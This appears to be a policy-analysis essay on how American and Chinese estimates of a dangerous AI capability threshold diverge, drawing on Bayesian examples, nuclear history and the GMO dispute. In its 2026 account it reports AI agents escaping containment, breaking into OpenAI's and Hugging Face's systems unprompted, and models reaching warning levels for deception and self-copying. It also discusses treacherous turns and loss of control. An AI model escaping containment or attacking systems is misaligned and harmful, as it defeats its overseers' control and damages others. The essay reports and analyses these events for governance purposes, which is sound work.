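People can also read a single event in opposite ways. *Apparent Bias* (Benoît and Dubra, 2019) describes a 1991 study in which Scott Plous divided participants by whether they thought nuclear deterrence made the United States safer or less safe. Everyone read the same article about a real incident in which a false alarm put the country on heightened readiness for nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Officials discovered the mistake within three minutes. Afterward, supporters of deterrence thought it safer than before, and opponents thought it less safe. Participants with strong convictions moved furthest apart.

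Plous also asked whether it was more important that the system had broken down or that the safeguards had worked. Those who chose the safeguards became more confident in deterrence, and those who chose the breakdown became less confident. He concluded that people's interpretations of evidence are biased toward what they already believe.

Benoît and Dubra argue that unbiased people would have done the same. A malfunction caught in time is good news if safety rests mainly on the safeguards and bad news if it rests mainly on the primary system, and reasonable people can differ on which it is. Most of Plous's participants had already heard of the false alarm. Those who trusted safeguards would have found such stories reassuring and so become supporters of deterrence. Another such story would then reassure them again, while further alarming people who cared more about breakdowns.

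Two states could draw opposite lessons from the same AI incidents. Suppose both start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that people can keep advanced AI under control. The first is 90 percent sure that safeguards matter more than breakdowns, and the second is 90 percent sure of the opposite. If safeguards matter more, a contained escape has a 30 percent chance of happening in a given period if AI is controllable and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. If breakdowns matter more, these figures are reversed. After one contained escape, the first state puts the chance that AI is controllable at 58 percent and the second puts it at 42 percent. After another, they put it at 65 and 35 percent. Both have followed the rules of probability, and a third contained escape would separate them further.

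On this account, the first incident of an unfamiliar kind should not drive existing camps further apart, because the camps do not yet differ in how they interpret such events. Later incidents of the same kind should, especially among experts who know the earlier cases well and still disagree. Benoît and Dubra find some support for this in past experiments, though none was designed to test their theory. They also note that the evidence for polarization in general is mixed. Several studies found polarization when participants reported how far their views had shifted, but not when researchers compared participants' ratings from before and after.

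The philosopher Dorst objects that the standard theory of rational belief rules out predictable polarization. It requires people's present opinions to match their best guess of what they will rationally think later, so anyone who expects to become more confident should be more confident already. Dorst would give up the standard theory, partly because it implies that rational people can never doubt their own rationality. Those who keep it can use his point to check a government's reasoning. A government that took comfort when a safeguard stopped an escape should have been ready to lower its threshold estimate if the safeguard had failed. If it would have taken comfort either way, it learned nothing from the incident.

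### Incidents and models that only one state knows about

The discussion so far assumes that both states see the same record, but real states rarely do. A state that trails in AI can watch its rival's products succeed in public while knowing little about what went wrong in testing.

Suppose a leader and a follower are both judging whether the leader's containment of AI agents is sound or weak. They use the odds from the earlier example of a harmless escape, where the two were equally likely at first. In ten runs, one agent escapes and does no harm. The leader knows this and should now think the containment is 75 percent likely to be weak. The follower knows only that nothing terrible happened, so it should put the chance of weak containment at 27 percent. If it wrongly assumes that it would have heard about any escape, it will put the chance at 11 percent. The follower might then copy the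 leader's methods just as the leader is losing confidence in them.

Secrecy can also make the leader less worried than the follower. Suppose the best public system is at level 50 and the leader has privately and safely tested one at 60. Under a uniform prior from 0 to 100, the follower then estimates the danger threshold at 75 and the leader at 80. If the secret model had behaved badly, the leader's estimate would have fallen instead. Outsiders who know only that a model is being kept secret cannot tell which has happened.

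Governments also depend on what their own companies notice and choose to report. In the early summer of 2026, OpenAI did not understand what its agents were doing, so officials in Washington could hardly have known more than officials in Beijing. If the agents had broken into OpenAI's systems but not Hugging Face's, other governments might have learned much less.

A follower can also misjudge how far the leader's record applies to its own systems. The leader's systems may have caused no harm because the leader filtered dangerous requests, monitored its agents and protected its models from theft. A follower that matches the leader's capability without these protections has a lower true threshold, but it may treat the leader's years without harm as evidence about its own threshold.

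### Reasons to want a large margin

The trailing state and the leading state may both want to believe that danger is far off. The trailing state must pass through its rival's present level to catch up, so it gains nothing from thinking that level dangerous. The leading state would lose its advantage if it stopped alone. Amadori and colleagues report that holders of the dominance doctrine expect even a small lead to become insurmountable once AI does most AI research, and some think a lead of only months could be decisive. National leaders who believe this would expect to lose a great deal by being cautious, which gives them a strong motive to doubt that caution is needed.

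But the leading state can also benefit from warnings. If an international halt would preserve its lead, it has a reason to say that danger is near, and its rival has a reason to distrust the warning. Knowing which state is ahead is therefore not enough to predict whose estimate will rise faster.

There is less evidence than one might expect that people believe what suits them. In a 1987 experiment that Benoît and Dubra re-examine, Ziva Kunda gave participants an article claiming that women who drank a lot of coffee risked a certain disease. When the article called the disease serious, women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than other participants did. When it called the disease common and harmless, heavy and light coffee drinkers found it equally convincing. Although this pattern suggests wishful thinking, the women who drank a lot of coffee apparently still took the warning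 seriously. They rated their own chance of getting the disease about 30 percent higher than women who drank little coffee did, whether the article had called it serious or harmless.

Officials might do the same with warnings about AI, dismissing them in public while taking them seriously in private. Two states' official statements would then differ more than their beliefs do.

The Cold War gave states a reason to sound less afraid than they were. *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (Nye, 2011) describes a "usability paradox": weapons that a country could never use would deter no one, so the military doctrine of both superpowers had to allow for some prospect of using them. The Soviet military argued about this openly. *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987) recounts that in 1965 General Talenskii called it a dangerous illusion to think that thermonuclear war could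 still serve political ends. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin replied that ruling out victory in advance was harmful because it led to "fatalism and passivity". He was objecting to the belief's effect on soldiers, whether or not it was true. An American analyst who read only Rybkin would have thought the Soviet Union less afraid of nuclear war than an analyst who read only Talenskii would have.

### When one state revises faster

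Any of these causes can lead one state to raise its estimate more than the other after each harmless step. Suppose two states both put the threshold at 10 when capability is at 2. Capability then rises to 14 in four equal steps without a disaster. After each step, the fast state raises its estimate by 80 percent of the increase in capability, and the slow state by 20 percent.

| Capability | Fast state's estimate | Fast state's margin | Slow state's estimate | Slow state's margin | Estimate gap |
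|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 12.4 | 7.4 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 11.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 11 | 17.2 | 6.2 | 11.8 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| 14 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 12.4 | −1.6 | 7.2 |

The fast state is less comfortable than it was at the start, because its margin has shrunk at every step. But it still believes that more than 5 points of safe progress remain, so it isn't obviously reckless. The slow state believes that AI has already passed the danger threshold.

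If disaster always struck as soon as capability crossed the threshold, the slow state could not sensibly put the threshold at 12.4 after AI had reached level 14 without disaster. A state that revised its estimate this slowly throughout would have had to be certain from the beginning that danger starts by level 12, and the record would have proved it wrong.

The slow state's position is coherent only if harm can be delayed or hidden, as in a passive loss of control or a treacherous turn. If the two states argued about the record, they would therefore be disagreeing about how long a disaster takes to appear and how likely anyone is to notice it.

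Two states can draw different lessons from the same record even if they disagree only about how long a triggered disaster would take to appear. Suppose both think that the latest step had a 20 percent chance of triggering a disaster. One expects the delay to average six months and the other expects it to average five years, and both assume it is exponentially distributed. After two quiet years, the state that expects a short delay puts the chance that a disaster is on its way at about 0.5 percent, while the other still puts it at 14 percent. The first could reasonably go on to the next level while the second wanted to go back.

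A government may also end up in the slow state's position through neglect. Officials might write a threshold into policy, adjust it a little after each review, and never ask what would have to be true for existing systems to be above it already. If the government cannot say what delayed or hidden harm it has in mind, or what evidence would change its view, its estimate is probably out of date.

### How the superpowers learned about nuclear weapons

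The United States and the Soviet Union had decades to learn about the same danger, nuclear weapons. In 1987 Nye divided the subject into five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of deterrent forces. He found that the two states had learned to different degrees in different areas. In 2011 he wrote that both had taken decades to adapt, and he called the history of their learning "uneven and halting".

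American and Soviet leaders came to agree on the destructive power of nuclear weapons within a few years. But in 1950, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, military planners on both sides seem to have expected that an American atomic air offensive would fail to defeat the Soviet Union. A committee of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had concluded that even an attack on seventy Soviet cities would not be enough. Everyone knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, but that had not settled what a nuclear war would do to a large country.

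The hydrogen bomb changed how leaders saw nuclear war. In November 1952 the United States set off an explosion equal to 10 million tons of TNT, and in the spring of 1954 it tested a device more than 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. That March, Winston Churchill wrote to President Eisenhower that four or five such bombs could wipe out several million people in London. Three days later the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said in a speech that another world war would mean "the end of world civilization". At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower told the Soviet leaders that a country using these weapons risked destroying itself. Nikita Khrushchev later recalled going home encouraged, because "our enemies probably feared us as much as we feared them". Holloway concludes that by the mid-1950s the leaders of each nuclear state knew that nuclear war was unacceptable and that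 the others knew it too.

These governments had opposite ideologies, distrusted each other and had strong reasons to play down the danger. Their leaders still came to similar views of it, because the tests produced evidence that both sides could see and neither could explain away. The Soviet view may have changed partly because Stalin died in March 1953, between the first great American explosion and Malenkov's speech, and different people took power. The two governments agreed only about the danger of war itself, and both went on building weapons for decades.

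Judgements about the rival, where the evidence was less clear, were often poor. In 1976, when the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, a group of prominent Americans expressed alarm at their country's weakness. Three years later Henry Kissinger predicted that this weakness would lead the Soviet Union to take many more risks, but Nye writes that the opposite happened.

Nye's earlier article also gives a small example of a state learning from its rival's apparent success. The US Air Force had been unsure whether it could safely keep rail-mobile missiles at their bases in peacetime. After watching the Soviet Union do this with its new SS-24 missile, it decided that the practice might be safe enough. The Americans could see the Soviet Union using the system, but they would have found it much harder to see an accident or near-miss on a Soviet base. Their conclusion may have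 been right, but a follower in AI would have the same sort of limited evidence about the leader.

### Modified crops in America and Europe

Friendly governments can disagree for decades even when they have largely the same scientific evidence, as the United States and Europe did over genetically modified crops. European countries approved no new modified crops after mid-1998, and The Scientist's *Trade dispute over GMOs reignites* reports that the United States responded by requesting formal consultations at the World Trade Organization. The legal scholar Carlarne records that the organisation ruled against Europe in 2006.

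The two systems remained different after the ruling. Kurzer and Skogstad explain that the European Union treats every modified product as new. It requires a scientific risk assessment before sale, labels on food and animal feed, and records that let officials trace a product through the supply chain. The United States had none of these requirements when Kurzer and Skogstad wrote, and far more modified crops had reached the market there.

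Much of the disagreement was about whether a modified plant counts as the same thing as a conventional one. Brookings' *France, the United States, and the Biotechnology Dispute* explains that American regulators look at the product, and see no need for special rules if a modified plant is not fundamentally different from its conventional relative. European regulators look at the production process, so they treat a modified plant separately even if it is physically very similar to an ordinary one.

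These approaches give different weight to a harmless record. On the American view, the long safety record of ordinary maize also applies to a new modified maize. On the European view, the modified maize belongs to a newer category with a much shorter record, and each product has to be assessed individually. Likewise, a government will apply most of the earlier record to a more capable AI model if it sees the model as another version of familiar software, but little of it if it sees the model as a new kind of system.

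Europe and the United States had swapped positions on regulating risk, so fixed national attitudes do not explain the gap between them well. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* likens European politics in the 1990s to American politics from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, when regulation was highly contentious and people distrusted both government and industry. American regulators of modified crops worked closely with companies and supported innovation, much as European regulators had in the 1970s. Likewise, a state that is more cautious about AI than its rival today may not remain so.

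The rules also matched each side's economic incentives. The United States was the world's leading producer of modified crops, so strict rules would have cost it more. Experience may have mattered too, as it did in the experiments on rare events. Americans ate food from modified crops every day, while many Europeans mostly read about the risks.

The crop dispute is better evidence of the two governments' policies than of their beliefs. A government may adopt strict rules without thinking a technology is very dangerous, perhaps because voters dislike it for other reasons. European officials did not claim that public concern alone was enough to justify restrictions, and Brookings notes that it is not enough under the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act before the science is certain. Still, outsiders could not have worked out from the rules alone how dangerous each government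 thought the crops were, and the same will be true of rival states' rules on AI.

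## How American and Chinese estimates have moved

Neither the United States nor China publishes an estimate of the danger threshold, so we can only infer changes from official documents, rules, tests, spending and speeches. These also reflect elections, trade disputes and each country's wish to beat the other.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Official documents | Which dangers officials recognise | Drafters reuse old phrases, and new leaders drop their predecessors' phrases |
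| Binding rules | Which precautions a government will impose on companies | Rules also depend on lobbying and on how much risk a government accepts |
| Testing before release | Which harms officials think a model might already cause | Some testing is secret, and a test for one harm reveals little about another |
| Spending and export controls | How much a government thinks AI is worth | Worried and unworried states may both spend heavily to keep up |
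| Leaders' statements | What a leader wants an audience to believe | The audience may be voters, investors or the rival |

Actions that go against a government's declared policy are usually the best evidence of how its threshold estimate has moved. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new government's estimate has risen. If the government won office promising to cut regulation, it would probably delete safety language anyway, say 95 percent of the time if its estimate had risen and 80 percent if it hadn't. The deletion should therefore raise the observer's probability only to 54 percent. The observer learns much more if the same government later restricts one of its own companies' models. Suppose it would do this 40 percent of the time if its estimate had fallen and 5 percent of the time otherwise. An observer who had put the chance of a fall at 50 percent should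 now put it at 89 percent.

Governments can change their terms for AI for reasons unrelated to its danger. In September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's list of the same agreements kept the term "AI". A researcher who counted mentions of superintelligence in American documents would find a sudden jump, even if officials had not changed their expectations of how powerful AI would become.

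### The United States

President Biden's order of October 2023 required reports on the largest models and listed the ability to evade human control through deception among their dangers. Loss of control was therefore a recognised risk in American policy when GPT-4 was the best public model.

Trump repealed Biden's AI order in January 2025. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform on the grounds that the order held back innovation, not that AI had turned out safer than Biden thought. Vice President JD Vance took a similar line in Paris in February 2025, when he said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The repeal therefore may not reflect a higher estimate of the danger threshold, even though GPT-4 and its successors had caused no catastrophe before it.

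Policy changed less than language did. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, treated AI as a race to win and encouraged developers to release downloadable models. It also acknowledged that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood, and recommended research on controlling them and government evaluations of their national security risks. The government had dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute the month before, but the institute continued to test models.

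One senior official did argue from the record of existing models. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sacks pointed out that no leading model had rapidly improved itself into a superintelligence, and that the best models were performing about equally well. This reasoning is close to upward drift. But the models of 2025 could not yet automate AI research, so their failure to improve themselves rapidly was weak evidence about what would happen once a model could automate it.

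Claude Mythos changed American policy within about two months. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. In June Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order focused on cybersecurity and rejected mandatory licensing.

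The government went further than the order later that month, when it forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls the result a "secret, de facto licensing system", because the administration has kept the voluntary framework from the public. The think tank is close to the Democrats and wants both countries to slow AI development, so it has reason to stress how far the administration had moved. But the restrictions on Anthropic were public, and they came from an administration that opposed regulation.

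This is good evidence that American officials had lowered their estimate of how capable an AI must be to be dangerous in the hands of hackers. It is weaker evidence that they had lowered their estimate for loss of control. The order against Anthropic cut off foreign nationals, which makes more sense as a response to hostile users than to a model that might escape from its makers.

The framework also exempts Chinese downloadable models, so they face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do. If officials cared only about capability, they would want to test any equally capable model, whoever made it. They may have exempted Chinese models because they thought these were still below the dangerous level. Commercial interests may also explain the exemption, since the administration reportedly considered acting against these models and met strong resistance from American technology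 companies.

The attack on Hugging Face in July tested American attitudes to loss of control more directly, because no person had ordered it. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and some members of Congress demanded hearings. In September the Center for American Progress said it was still unclear whether the federal government was investigating. Bessent's agenda for talks with China included guardrails to keep powerful models from reaching "non-state actors". Reuters reported that American officials had also suggested asking American and Chinese developers to police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Most of these proposals were about who gets to use AI, and would do less about agents that attack without anyone telling them to, although sharing information might help with both.

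On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The remark is weak evidence of his threshold estimate, because an official could have made it if he thought AI harmless, or if he thought it very dangerous but expected China to keep going.

Trump's statements that autumn show no clear direction. On 24 September, the day he received Xi Jinping at the White House, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. That week he agreed to a dialogue with China about AI's risks. By 2 October he was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and had announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.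 On 19 November he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In China's account of his meeting with Xi that day, he called for more cooperation on superintelligence. His estimate of the danger threshold probably did not move that often in two months. The statements are easier to explain if he wanted both to talk with China and to keep the American lead, and emphasised one or the other depending on the audience.

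Bessent sounded more concerned than the president. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two men's speeches would suggest different American estimates.

Congress has moved further than the White House, at least in proposed legislation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside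 AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act fits a fear of losing control of AI better than anything the administration has adopted, because liability for unintended actions and limits on growth would make sense even if nobody misused AI. None of the proposals was law on 4 December. They show what their sponsors believe, or think voters want after a summer of alarming news, and should not count as the American state's estimate.

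### China

Chinese officials have said for years that AI must stay under human control. The phrase appears in the ethical norms that a government committee issued in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in October 2023. Xi used nearly the same words at the White House in September 2026 and in Shenzhen that November, so those remarks are little evidence that his estimate had moved. The setting had changed, though. The Business Times describes the September meeting as the first time the American and Chinese leaders jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

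Technical documents show more movement. In September 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Its list of risks included AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself and trying to seize control from people. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Version 2.0 of the framework, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Over the same months the American government was removing safety language from its documents.

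Chinese documents do not always use "loss of control" in the same sense as Western ones. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by the Center for American Progress, has found many Chinese definitions of the term. Version 2.0 of the framework, for instance, also uses it for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to the wrong people. A government could write a great deal about this kind of loss of control without worrying much that AI systems will stop obeying.

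China's binding rules are stricter than the American ones, but they mostly serve a different purpose. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a safety assessment and file their algorithms with the government before offering many generative AI services to the public. A commentary in Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, contrasts these compulsory steps with Washington's reliance on voluntary cooperation. TC260's February 2024 instructions for the assessment require a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Most of these risks concern a model's output, such as calls to overthrow the state, discriminatory remarks or false information.

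A model could pass such an assessment and still be dangerous in the ways that worried OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or tests without offering them to the public. If a Chinese company's agents had escaped from an internal evaluation, as OpenAI's did, the company would not have been required to file the model they ran on. A long list of compulsory filings is therefore evidence that China's government wants to control what AI tells its citizens, but only weak evidence that it believes the threshold for catastrophe is low.

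In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety company, published the closest thing to a Chinese threshold estimate, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "red lines", which no model should cross, and "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings. In a companion report, the laboratory tested recent Chinese and Western models and found that none had crossed a red line. None had reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models had reached the yellow line for deception or for copying themselves, and most models had reached it for persuasion. The researchers could not rule out that most models had also reached it for biological and chemical dangers.

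OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about biology the same month, when it tightened its safeguards without proof that its new system was dangerous. So researchers in the two countries, testing similar models, were uncertain about much the same thing. The Shanghai framework is voluntary, however, and is not a statement of government policy. Chinese policy could be more relaxed or more cautious than the framework.

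The main reason to think the Chinese government more relaxed about AI danger is its policy on downloadable models. Once a company has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Xi had discussed openness before human control in his speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, China's new international body for AI. Some observers thought his remarks on human control hinted at limits on open models if security problems arose.

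Beijing could estimate a low threshold and still allow open release if Chinese models are some way below it. Suppose the best American model has a capability of 62, the best Chinese model has 55, and both governments think danger begins at 70. The American margin is 8 points and the Chinese margin is 15, so Beijing could feel free to let companies release their models openly even though it shares Washington's estimate. Washington also encouraged open models in the *Action Plan*. China's policy will become better evidence of Beijing's estimate as Chinese models approach the level at which American officials began to restrict American companies.

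China's public reaction to the incidents of 2026 was mainly about American companies. Around the start of September, the state broadcaster, China Central Television, published a post with two principles for AI talks, which many observers took as Beijing's conditions. The two sides must distinguish "a genuine security threat" from technological competition, and American rules must first work on American companies. The broadcaster attacked Anthropic and asked whether Washington should investigate its own developers, and have outsiders audit them, before asking China to restrict its models. It also raised the possibility of joint testing of capabilities that could cause serious harm, and perhaps joint regulation.

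The Center for American Progress infers that the Communist Party probably sees the greatest danger in an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. It infers that the Party also probably believes it has its own companies under control. In the notation used earlier, Chinese officials would think the same capability *c* is safer in China because the safeguards *s* are better there. The two governments would then have different thresholds in mind depending on whose model they were discussing. This is a guess about private beliefs, but the broadcaster's post is consistent with it.

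### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first intergovernmental talks on AI. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow, and a government could make it while thinking that AI was unreliable, that AI might one day get out of control, or simply that generals should not hand such a decision to any machine.

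Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) finds "a mutually useful ambiguity" in the two governments' accounts of the summit, with Washington advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai considered the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

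Reports then conflicted about whether the talks would happen. Reuters reported in July that officials would meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the planned meeting as the first AI dialogue under Trump. A later report denied that there would be any discussion of AI.

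The talks did take place, on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry confirming that the two sides held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade consultations, in the United States. The AI talks were part of a trade meeting, which may explain some of the confusion. The spokesman announced no separate result on AI, but Bessent had pressed that weekend for a channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents.

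The two presidents approved that channel a few days later. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists two results on AI: a regular dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House announced the same two results.

Neither government has said publicly what would count as an incident. As late as 17 November, public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 20 September, while the delegations were still meeting, an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment. The published terms do not indicate whether Washington would now have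 to tell Beijing about such an escape. A list of incidents that require a warning, if the governments agreed on one, would reveal more about their threshold estimates than their speeches have.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue that month or counted this meeting as the exchange. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, but it is uncertain how far, because Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" and, more narrowly, to "major" military operations.

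*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the account by China's state news agency Xinhua, does not mention a military agreement. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

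A government's willingness to talk about AI does not clearly show that it is worried about the danger. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials recommended the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race. A government that is not worried about its own models could therefore still send a delegation to learn about its rival's.

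### The two records side by side

| Shared event | American response | Chinese response | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Reporting order in October | Filing rules in August, Global AI Governance Initiative in October | Both more cautious within eight months |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Race-centred *Action Plan* in July | Xi's call for early warning in April, stronger language on loss of control in September | Apart, mainly in words |
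| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Testing order and restrictions on Anthropic in June | Agreement in May to hold AI talks, Kimi K3 released for download in July | The United States more cautious within two months, little visible change in China |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | No pause, but an incident channel in September and new bills by December | Conditions for talks around the start of September, the same incident channel | Both slightly more cautious within about two months |

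The American and Chinese governments responded to GPT-4 at about the same time but for different purposes, since China's filing rules were largely about political and social content. But that November, at the first AI Safety Summit, both signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

The gap between American and Chinese estimates seemed to widen in 2025, apparently because the United States raised its estimate. DeepSeek's R1 model may have had little to do with that. Trump repealed Biden's AI order on 20 January, the day R1 was released, and Republicans had promised the repeal six months earlier. R1 did strengthen the American belief that China was close behind, but that is a reason to move faster regardless of how dangerous one thinks AI is. The gap may have widened more because the government in Washington changed than because the two states learned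 different lessons from AI's record.

Mythos produced the clearest change in either country, making the United States more cautious even though it had less appetite for regulation than China. But because Mythos was an American model, American officials could test it and talk to its makers, while Chinese officials had to rely mostly on what Anthropic published and what they could learn by other means. China's slower response could reflect a higher estimate of the danger threshold, poorer information or the absence of a Chinese model that needed restricting.

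The Hugging Face attack is the only event in the table that was mainly about control, and it moved both governments less than Mythos moved Washington. This is odd if loss of control is the danger they fear most. One explanation is that criminal cyberattacks were a familiar threat that agencies already handled, while neither government had an office responsible for responding when AI agents acted by themselves. Another is that officials, like sceptics, saw the attack as one company's accident.

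### Converging on a few dangers, or staying apart

GCSP's article makes the case for convergence. It finds that governments with very different political systems keep naming the same dangers: attacks on computer systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot predict or control. It also finds that several countries are adopting similar methods of regulation. China's TC260 framework and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June, both use training computation to identify the most advanced systems. South Korea uses about 10²⁶ operations as a reference point, and the Chinese and American thresholds are similar. Several governments also want developers to test models before release and report serious incidents quickly.

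The United States and China agree most on keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and criminals. Bessent's proposed protocol, the American order of June and China's framework all address this, and neither state gains when a third party attacks it. GCSP calls loss of control the most debated of the four dangers and the hardest to define. Similar methods can also hide different beliefs. Two governments that both test models before release may be looking for different things, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations only sets the point where scrutiny begins.

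On the opposing view, rivalry will keep the two governments apart even where they fear the same thing. "Both sides have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe," the political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but both have also proclaimed AI's value for global competition. The article quotes Trump saying "whoever wins with AI wins".

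Plenty of evidence from 2026 supports this view. Before the May summit, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the restrictions could strain improving relations. The day after the meeting, Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

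By that last argument, concern about AI is a reason to speed up, because if the rival's models are the ones to fear, each frightening incident makes staying ahead more urgent. American officials could therefore lower their estimate of the danger threshold while speeding up development. An observer who inferred their estimate from their pace would wrongly conclude that it had risen.

Chinese statements need similar caution. If both governments agreed to stop at a fixed level of capability, the United States would reach it first and China could then catch up. When Xi urges that AI remain under human control, he may believe danger is near, but he also risks less than Trump would by making the same appeal. Officials in each country therefore have a reason to discount the other's warnings.

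There is good evidence that American and Chinese estimates have converged on misuse, because the American government restricted its own companies contrary to its declared policy. For loss of control, the evidence is mostly what the two states have said, and much of what China has said predates the systems now causing alarm. The two states could have nearly the same estimate of the threshold for loss of control and be kept apart by mistrust, or they could use similar phrases but have quite different estimates. Neither government has named a level of capability at which it would stop.

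## What a widening gap does to deterrence, and how it could be kept small

Two governments can manage a constant disagreement about the danger threshold. If one will stop at 65 and the other at 90, each can learn the other's limit, and they can negotiate once over the 25-point gap. But if one estimate rises faster than the other, the limits keep changing and any agreement goes out of date.

### When one state would stop and the other goes on

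A widening gap has no practical effect at first, because both states still have a margin and would build the next system anyway. It begins to matter when capability reaches the danger threshold estimated by the slow state, which has raised its estimate less after each harmless step. The slow state then wants to stop, but the fast state still expects several more points of safe progress. Shared-fear deterrence fails at this point, even though the slow state is no less afraid than before, because it works only if both states fear the same next step.

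The slow state can follow its rival against its own judgement, press for a halt, or act against the rival's project. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that it values catastrophe at −100, defeat at −50 and victory at 10. Suppose it also values an attack on the project, including the risk of war, at −60. If it has an even chance of winning the race, it should prefer following to attacking unless following brings a chance of catastrophe above 50 percent. If it has only a 1 in 10 chance of winning, it should prefer to attack once the chance of catastrophe passes about 29 percent. The slow state grows more afraid with each step beyond its estimate of the danger threshold, so it may follow at first and attack later, and it will attack sooner if it is far behind.

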